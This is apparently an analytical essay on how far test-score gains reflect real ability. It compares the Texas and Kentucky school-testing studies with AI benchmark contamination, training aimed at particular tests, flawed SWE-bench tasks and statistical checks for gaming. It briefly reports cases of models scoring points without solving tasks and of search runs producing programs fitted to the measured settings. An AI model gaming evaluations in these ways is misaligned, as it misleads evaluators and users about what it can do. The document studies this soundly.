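Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test, TAAS, but only 0.13 on the national test, NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49, while pupils of colour as a whole gained 0.15 on NAEP. If NAEP measured the right skills, about 40% of white pupils' TAAS gain was real, and perhaps 30% of the gain was real for the group that improved most on TAAS.

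The Texas mathematics results show that a score can be inflated while pupils make real progress. Texan fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils nationwide. They gained much more on TAAS over a similar period. Texan eighth-graders did only slightly better than pupils nationwide on NAEP, but again made very large gains on TAAS.

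Klein and colleagues also compared Texas with the rest of the country, which helps show how much of the gain came from the state's testing programme. White fourth-graders' gain in reading was only 0.08 standard deviations larger than the national one, and pupils of colour did no better than those elsewhere. The programme therefore cannot explain much of the improvement in reading. But the improvement was still real, just as an AI model that improves because chips got cheaper has still improved.

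In a smaller study, researchers gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools a few weeks after TAAS. Pupils who did well on TAAS tended to do well on the other tests, with correlations of about 0.5. Schools' average scores on the three tests agreed closely with each other, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.88, but had almost no relationship with their TAAS averages. TAAS was therefore a reasonable guide to which pupils were stronger, but not to which schools were. Differences in how much schools prepared for TAAS could produce this pattern, though the researchers were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state.

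Defenders of the Texas gains had some good replies. NAEP and TAAS did not cover identical material, and Klein and colleagues did not compare their contents in detail. They quoted the testing expert Robert Linn, who wrote that a divergence between two tests doesn't prove that NAEP is right. Pupils may also try less hard on a test with no consequences, but this would distort the gains only if their effort changed over time. Another RAND study from the same year, by David Grissmer and colleagues, found that Texas had higher NAEP scores than other states after adjusting for differences between their pupils. That is compatible with inflation, since a state can have good schools and still exaggerate how quickly they are improving.

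Other errors may make the estimate of inflation too low. Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP over time, and more pupils dropped out of school, both of which would raise its NAEP average. Some pupils also did so well on TAAS that their scores could hardly rise further. In the 20 schools, 7% of pupils got 95% of the reading questions right.

*Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, and a spokeswoman for the education department said that officials were "real happy" with five years of progress. But in a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for the early gains than better knowledge or skills.

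RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* then examined how much of Kentucky's gains reflected real learning. Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that found inflated scores or unwanted test preparation. Education Week (January 1998) reported on an outside review whose authors would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the test. The change would have delayed teachers' bonuses by at least two years. State officials nevertheless called the review "useful and generally supportive".

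Researchers can also look for score inflation within a single test. *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) explored a method for finding questions that have become unusually easy compared with the rest of the test. An AI evaluator could similarly check whether a model's gains are concentrated in the oldest or most widely copied tasks. If preparation has made every question easier to the same degree, this method will not detect the inflation.

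Auditing an AI model is easier than auditing a school in some ways. A model doesn't get bored when nothing depends on the result, and an evaluator can give an old model and a new one the same test on the same day instead of waiting four years for the next round. Keeping the test secret is harder, because questions usually pass through the developer's servers. Publishing a ranking also attaches stakes to the audit.

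### When scores understate capability

A score can also be too low, but this affects the comparison of rates only if the size of the error changes. If every model's score is 10 points too low, the gains from one model to the next are still correct.

Log-odds may be a better unit than percentage points in theory, but near the top of the scale they are very sensitive to grading mistakes. If a share b of the tasks is impossible to solve because of such mistakes, a model that could do a share c of properly made tasks will score (1 − b) × c. With 5% of tasks broken, a model that improves from 95% to 99% on properly made tasks appears to go from 90.3% to 94.1%. The measured gain is 3.8 percentage points instead of 4, but in log-odds it is 0.54 instead of 1.65, so about two-thirds of the improvement does not show up in the score.

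Saturation has a similar effect even if the test items have no flaws. Once scores are near the maximum, they have little room to rise, so a developer can appear to have stopped making progress while its models are still improving.

A weak harness or a tight budget can also hide ability. In an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski discusses MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The hardest programs had about 100,000 lines, and the best systems had not completed them with up to roughly a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens. If he is right, the score depends on both the evaluator's budget and the system's skill.

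Harnesses usually improve over time. If an evaluator tests an old model with a poor harness and a new model with a good one, the score rises faster than the models' ability. To compare the models fairly, the evaluator would have to retest the old one with the new harness.

Most benchmarks also report one model's results on one attempt, whereas users can try again or ask another model. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks. The best model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. A perfect selector that sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would have raised the average to 88.8%.

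The paper describes this as a 54% reduction in errors, or 82% if the selector can also choose among several answers. But the average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of only 36%. The researchers got 54% by averaging the percentage reductions on each benchmark, so a score increase from 97.4% to 99.5% on an easy programming test counts for far more than one from 40.8% to 49.0% on the much harder Terminal-Bench.

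The 82% figure assumes that users can always pick out a correct answer when the model produces one, which no customer can do, and that checking the answers takes no effort. So only users who can recognise a right answer, such as programmers with tests to run, can get more from a model than its single-attempt score suggests.

### What each kind of evidence can rule out

None of the available evidence measures capability directly. But different kinds of evidence exclude different explanations of a score gain.

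| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in the same format | The whole gain came from memorised answers | The model has become better only at that format |
| Training experiments with known data | A given kind of practice never carries over to other tasks | How much of that practice commercial developers do |
| Scores on other benchmarks | The gain is confined to one test | Developers optimised for the other tests too |
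| A hidden audit test | Practice aimed at the published test explains the whole gain | The audit measures a different skill |
| Measurements of real work | The gain has no practical use | Better tools or more experienced users caused the improvement |

If a model does as well on new questions as on old ones, memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for its score. A lower score on the new questions is weaker evidence that it memorised the old answers, because the new questions may just be harder. Running older models on both sets helps to separate these explanations, because a harder set should lower their scores too.

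To show that capability rises as fast as scores, a study would have to choose its unit in advance, test the same models on a benchmark and an unrewarded audit, and divide the audit gain by the benchmark gain. A ratio near 1 would mean that capability rose about as fast as scores, and a ratio of 0.4 would match the white pupils' reading gains in Texas. If two models score 70% and 80% on both tests, and each test has 500 independent tasks, chance gives each gain a standard error of about 2.7 points and the ratio a standard error of nearly 0.4. The study could not reliably distinguish a gain that was all capability from one that was only half capability unless it compared many models or used much longer tests.

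## How much of a score gain is specific to the test?

To find out how much of a score gain is specific to the test, researchers can write a fresh copy of an old benchmark and check whether models do worse on it. They can also train a model on a benchmark, or on similar data, and check what else improves. Researchers tried fresh copies first, and scores fell less than many had feared.

### Fresh copies of old tests

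By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test photographs for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

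The fall in a model's score has three possible parts:

old score − new score = adaptation to the old images + difference in difficulty + chance.

Chance is unlikely to explain more than about a point of the fall in accuracy on the 10,000 new ImageNet photographs. A single model's accuracy could fall because the model was adapted to the old images or because the new ones are harder, so Recht and colleagues tested models from a whole decade. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if adaptation explained the fall, their accuracy should have fallen most, but it tended to fall least. Between AlexNet, an influential early neural network, and the best model in the study, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones. In log-odds, the gain was about 9% smaller on the new images than on the old ones, but on either measure nearly all the progress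 carried over.

The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest images they had collected, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

The ranking of the models hardly changed either. ImageNet scores were therefore a good guide to which model was better, though not to its accuracy on new photographs. Models can keep their ranking and still lose much of their gain, so a preserved ranking, now the standard defence of old benchmarks, is weaker evidence than it sounds. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on an old test and 60%, 65% and 70% on a new one, the ranking is the same but half of the gain has disappeared. The ImageNet result is reassuring because the gains carried over to the new photographs as well as the ranking.

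*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, to check whether image classification was a special case. During a contest, entrants see their score on one part of the test set, and their score on the rest decides the winner. Kaggle normally splits the set at random, so a systematic difference between the two scores should come from entrants adapting their models to the part whose scores they see.

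In 33 of the 34 contests that measured accuracy, the two scores rose together. In the other, the organisers confirmed a problem with the split. Even among the top tenth of entries, the effect of adaptation was typically less than 1 percentage point. Larger gaps appeared in contests with very small tests, including one that showed entrants their results on only 90 items. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of contests, also found that the two scores generally moved in parallel, though with considerable variation.

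But Kaggle's entrants did not have the test answers. They could adapt only by submitting an entry, looking at the score and trying again. By contrast, a language model's training data may include the answers.

### A new set of school mathematics problems

GSM8k is a public benchmark of school mathematics problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from AI, to form a second test called GSM1k. They then checked how well the two sets matched. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes. Two models that predate GSM8k's publication scored about the same on both sets.

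The newer models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models consistently did worse on the new problems, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose, so memorisation probably explains only part of the difference.

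The models with inflated scores had still learned to solve some new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers. This is plausible, but it limits how far the result applies to harder tests. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8k, so they had little to gain from remembering answers, but they might gain a lot on a test with many problems they can't solve.

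### Equivalents that filters miss

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text. The filter for GPT-3, for example, looked for runs of 13 matching words. Such a filter misses equivalent questions that are worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for these equivalents, which they call semantic duplicates. They define the term broadly, so a training example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

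The study used Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the data from the earlier, much larger stage, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its content and found the training texts closest to each test item. An AI judge then decided which of those texts were equivalent to the test item. The judge found at least one equivalent for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

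The MBPP figure is more reliable than the CodeForces one. About 40% of the closest matches to MBPP items were equivalents, so a few mistakes by the judge would barely change the figure. Equivalents of CodeForces problems were rarer, and the judge checked 500 candidates per problem, 100 from each of five datasets. If it wrongly accepted one candidate in 500, it would find at least one false match for about 63% of problems. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. They also missed some real equivalents, because the judge overlooked many and they could not search all of the data.

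Standard filters removed few of the equivalents. The researchers reproduced published methods from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, and no single method removed more than 6.5%. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.6% of those for MBPP. Olmo's data even contained exact copies of about half the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this. Some developers now check for similar meaning as well as similar wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items.

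Some of this may not be contamination. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's data contains another program that does the same job. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a programming course would normally include exercises like it. Equivalent programs are a problem for a benchmark only if they raise its score by more than they raise capability.

### What training on the equivalents does

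Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by splitting each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of one half, then tested it on both halves and on a related control benchmark. The control for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, was a set of detective mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. The table gives the score changes in percentage points.

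| Benchmark | Training material | Half used in training | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Equivalents | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Equivalents | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on items it had not seen, so it had learned something about MuSR problems in general. But it did no better on the detective mysteries, a pattern the researchers call shallow generalisation. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items did not help, so exposure to the same subject matter can't explain the gain.

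Testing the model on new questions in the same style as MuSR's would not have shown that this gain was specific to the test. Similarly, the GSM1k results rule out a large benefit from memorised answers in the leading models, but they don't rule out a benefit from specialising in GSM8k's style of problem.

Training on MBPP equivalents had almost the opposite result. It raised the HumanEval score more than the MBPP score, so practice for one programming test clearly helped with another.

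The MuSR control is weak because Olmo 3 got 28% of the detective mysteries right, when guessing would have got about 24%. The mysteries may have been too hard for a real improvement in reasoning to show. The ZebraLogic control is weak because it uses science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions that Olmo trained on, and better solutions produced larger gains, so some of the improvement may come from learning how a stronger model reasons.

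In the experiments above, the model trained only on benchmark material. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion of such material. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given test item. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained on clean data.

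Calling the rate "realistic" needs some qualification, because it came from simple Python exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the search had found no equivalents of MuSR items. The added examples made up 5% of the training set. Olmo's lead was 11.4 points, but it appeared only late in training, and 6.4 points of it matched a fall in the clean model's score. The two Qwen models gave steadier results. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and were far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

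### Practice at the task

A model's score can also rise because it has practised a type of question, even if it has seen no equivalents of the test questions. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same practice before the test (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). This removed the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones.

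Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. They compared a Qwen model that had not been trained to answer such questions with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. In the published results, the trained versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on one problem with a known answer, followed by the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding responses that matched the model's own most common one. After this training, the average gap nearly vanished.

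They conclude that much of the original 27 points came from familiarity with the task. But the practice may have taught the untrained model to reason better, in which case the models would have ended up level because they had all learned something useful. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the models had just memorised answers, because a model that practised on half of a benchmark did almost as well on the other half.

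DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on a much stronger model's solutions, were the only group to stay ahead after all the models had been given practice for the test. So training that raises a benchmark score can produce gains that practice alone does not match, and the source of the training data seems to matter.

### Training for SWE-bench

The clearest case of training for one benchmark comes from programming. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examines seven public models that other teams had trained on records of AI systems fixing GitHub issues. The researchers built three new tests from the code of Django, the project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. If the training had improved the models' general programming ability, they should have done better on other tasks in the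 same code. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

The table compares the seven models with the versions they started from. The medians are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Median change (pp) | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +27.4 | 7 of 7 |
| Write a Django method from its description | +2.5 | 6 of 7 |
| Complete a half-written Django method | −5.0 | 1 of 7 |
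| Repair a broken Django method | −6.7 | 1 of 7 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.9 | 2 of 7 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Most of the rises were on one test, where the largest was 4.7 points. The fall in repair is the most surprising, because the models had been trained to fix faults. Shibaev and colleagues then trained two models on each of the three Django tasks themselves. Every model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it had practised, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks.

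These tests may understate what the seven models learned. On SWE-bench, a model uses a harness to search a project, edit files and run code over many steps. The new tests gave it one attempt at a single answer. One starting model solved 7% of SWE-bench Verified but 47% of the Django repairs, which suggests that many of its SWE-bench failures had more to do with managing the steps than with writing code. Learning to manage them would help a customer who wanted an automated programmer, but none of the other tests would detect that improvement.

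Two of the models also sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which explains some of the worst results. Each model had only one run, so small changes mean little. Even if we ignore the scores that fell, the rises are far smaller than a typical gain of 27 points on SWE-bench.

### Searching for a higher score

Optimisation can also be specific to a test even when the models themselves do not change. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three leading commercial models tried to speed up programs for graphics chips. A harness measured each new version on a few settings, such as particular problem sizes, and kept it if it was the fastest so far. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the winning program on a setting not used in the search.

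The search made the program at least 5% faster in 53 runs. The improvement carried over to the new setting in 37 of these, sometimes in full, but not in the other 16 (30%). Two of the 16 failed only because the program was already running about as fast as the chip allowed. In the other 14, the winning program suited the measured settings at the expense of others, which nobody had asked the models to do. In some cases, the program was slower than the original or gave wrong answers on the new setting. So a system can score well without doing the task the test's designers had in mind.

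The 30% may be slightly too low, because in four of the runs that passed, the task description had revealed the new setting and the model had prepared for it. The figure is also a share of winning programs, not of the total gain in speed. Gallego used one type of chip and ran most combinations of model and task only once, so the rate could easily differ in another study.

He also derives a limit on how far a search like this can inflate a score. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, the test has N independent items, and the developer learns only which of two entries did better, k times. With 95% confidence, the score exceeds the true value by no more than

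√((0.69(k + 1) + 3) / 2N).

After 100 comparisons, the limit is about 27 percentage points for a test with 500 items but only 1.2 for one with 250,000, the size of the public test in one popular Kaggle contest. These are worst cases, and most developers would stay far below them. But they help explain why scores were reliable on Kaggle's large tests but not on its tiny ones. Gallego's programs each faced only a few settings. With three settings and ten comparisons, the limit is larger than the whole scale, so a high score doesn't guarantee good performance in other settings.

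The formula doesn't cover a developer who trains on the answers, and a large test offers no protection against that.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text were likely to have seen some of the tasks. Developers still reported their scores on the benchmark in launches for the next eighteen months. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score and advised others to do the same.

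By then progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were the cause, so it had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

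That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every fair task and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84%, not far above the record at the time. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed", but had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%.

Flawed tests make scores too low, but OpenAI also found evidence that memorisation can make them too high. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. If the model solved them all by remembering the original fixes, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. It may have solved some in other ways. In one Django task, its reasoning mentioned a feature that it associated with a later version of Django. That knowledge gave it an unfair advantage on the test, but knowing Django's history would also help a working programmer.

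OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or precise details of the problem for at least some tasks, though OpenAI did not say how many. It concluded that rising scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" in training. The audit proves that the models had seen some of the material, but not that exposure explained most of the recent gains. To establish that, OpenAI would need to compare models with different amounts of exposure.

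OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its models seemed to have memorised much less of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to July 8, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

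Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, which is surprising given how many tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that would accept an incomplete fix, but by either count, more than 23% of all tasks had other faults, mostly hidden or misleading requirements. A model that failed all of those could not have scored above 77%, so the leading model must have passed some of them, whether by sensible guesses, from memory or by other means. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models scored points without solving the tasks.

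OpenAI was not a neutral judge of SWE-Bench Pro, because its own models competed on it. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without listing the broken tasks. With that list, anyone could compare models' progress on the sound tasks with their progress on the broken ones.

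Ganhotra also points out that developers acknowledge the problem in footnotes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it published a SWE-Bench Pro score but mentioned evidence of memorisation. Anthropic published scores on several versions of SWE-bench when it launched Opus 4.7, and said that its checks had flagged some problems in them.

### How wide the range is

Estimates of the test-specific share of a gain in these studies range from almost none to almost all. For ImageNet, the share was at most about a tenth. For the seven models trained on GitHub issues, almost none of the gain appeared on the other four tests. The share depends heavily on how closely the optimisation imitated the benchmark. The evidence is weakest for the highest estimates, because a gain that does not appear on one control test might have appeared on a better one.

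Commercial developers combine general training with narrow practice. Experiments on small models can suggest how well each transfers, but they can't show how much of each a developer uses, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training data.

The transfer rates may not apply to larger models either. Mistral Large seemed to rely less on memorisation of GSM8k than smaller Mistral models did, but larger models may also memorise more of their training data. A developer could find out for its own model by training one version with the benchmark-like data and another with ordinary data in its place, then testing both on tasks that resemble neither dataset. Doing this at the scale of a leading model would be very expensive, and no developer has published such an experiment.

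## Do gains on one benchmark appear on others?

Training for one benchmark can raise that score without raising others, but the leading commercial models have improved on almost every benchmark at once. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. If developers prepare for only a few tests, scores on the rest should lag. Checking this requires a way to compare scores on tests of very different difficulty.

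### Putting different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so most models had taken only a few of the tests. They estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

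C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. It is higher when the tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Scores from models that have taken several tests show which tests are harder, so models with no test in common can still be compared. The calculation does not use data on release dates or computing power.

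The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Suppose that system A has taken only WeirdML and system B only ARC-AGI. If p is a system's score, rearranging the formula gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α.

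| System | Test | Score | Log-odds | Log-odds divided by slope | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | WeirdML | 59% | 0.36 | 4.5 | 150 |
| B | ARC-AGI | 65% | 0.62 | 2.9 | 148 |

System A comes out slightly ahead despite its lower percentage, because a small difference in capability has a large effect on ARC-AGI scores. In practice, one score is not enough, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The index combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

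On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers repeated the calculation 100 times with random selections of benchmarks and got a median of 0.54, so the trend does not depend on a few benchmarks.

### Testing for gaming

Because a random selection mixes benchmarks that developers care about with ones they may ignore, Ho and colleagues also separated the two kinds. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, had publicly reported a score on it. SWE-bench Verified met this condition, but GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, did not.

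The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created since 2024. They compared nine benchmarks that developers had reported with ten that developers had not, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Separate estimates have no common scale, so the researchers included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor and fixed its difficulty and slope. They repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the results.

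Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers had reported than on others. This gap is about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The paper equates it with two months of progress, which matches the faster pace it found after April 2024. At the overall pace of 0.55 units a year, the gap would equal about two and a half months.

The researchers tested whether chance could explain the difference by shuffling the benchmarks into random groups 100 times for each anchor. The random groups often differed by as much as the original ones. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result was not statistically significant.

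The paper does not report how large a difference the test could have detected, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If the differences between random groups follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether the p-values count differences in both directions. The true difference would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five. The result is hard to reconcile with a lead of a full year on the reported benchmarks, but compatible with a lead of several months or none.

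The test-specific share of a gain could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range. If the whole 0.12-unit lead had built up between GPT-4 and GPT-5, about 11% of the apparent improvement on the reported benchmarks would be specific to them. If the lead were 0.4 units, which the data do not clearly exclude, that share would be nearly 40%.

Even with more data, comparing the two groups could reveal gaming only if it were uneven, for example if some developers did much more of it than others with equally good models. If leaked questions added 0.2 to every model's log-odds on WeirdML, the calculation would underestimate WeirdML's difficulty by 2.5 points and leave every model's estimated capability unchanged. If stronger models gained more from the leak, in proportion to their capability, the calculation would only give WeirdML a steeper slope.

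The grouping is also crude, because a developer may practise on a benchmark without publishing a score, or publish one without having practised. Ho and colleagues also left out systems tuned for a single benchmark, such as the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. That makes sense for an index of general capability, but it removes some of the most likely cases of gaming. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work, and two of the five researchers were its employees.

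### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the models are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was only somewhat higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

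Researchers can also look for a common factor, a single quantity that accounts for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the figure is usually 40% to 60%.

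Some of this agreement arises because models improve over time. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so a sample that includes both will show a high correlation between almost any two tests. Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the average trend in each benchmark. The common factor still explained 77% of the variation, and the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. A model that is better at mathematics than is typical for its date therefore tends to be better at programming too.

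The size of the common factor depends on the models and tests in the sample. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the largest component explained only about half of the variation in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found one, and links the difference to a lack of variety in the tests. Krakauer's figure fell to 64% for models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but he had only four of them.

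Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared just two benchmarks, the programming test SWE-bench Verified and the science test GPQA Diamond. Scores on the two had a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models from ten developers, so the programming score accounts for about half of the variation in the science score. Five models released after Amin had finalised his equation all scored within the range it predicted, but that range was 32 percentage points wide, which made the test easy to pass. Most of the scores also came from the developers themselves.

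Like a preserved ranking, even a perfect correlation would not show that the gains on two benchmarks are equally large.

### Developers' profiles

Some of the variation that the common factor doesn't explain is noise, but some depends on who made the model. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and completing long office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant, though it fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming.

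Later data support the same profile. Epoch AI calculated separate indexes from software and mathematics benchmarks in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within 1 point of their general scores.

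These separate indexes cannot show whether AI has improved faster in one subject, such as software, than in another, such as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indexes can still show when a developer moves ahead in one subject.

Amin compared each model's GPQA Diamond score with the score predicted from its SWE-bench result. Google's models scored on average 5.5 points above the prediction, and Anthropic's 6.9 points below. These gaps can change quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below, while Opus 4.6 was about 3.5 above. DeepSeek moved from 11.2 points above to 4.7 below over four releases. Part of a gap may also come from the test conditions, because running GPT-5.4 with more computation changed its gap by 7.8 points without retraining.

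Krakauer offers another piece of evidence for specialisation, but it is weak. After he removed the common factor, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, which would fit models being stronger in one area and weaker in another. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the common factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

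Developers' score profiles suggest that developers have some control over which scores rise, which would be odd if all the scores depended on one underlying ability. The profiles are not evidence that scores are inflated. Claude's high software scores may reflect real skill in the work its customers pay for, and theory predicts that developers will specialise if the skills that are easier to improve differ from one developer to another.

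### Three explanations for the common factor

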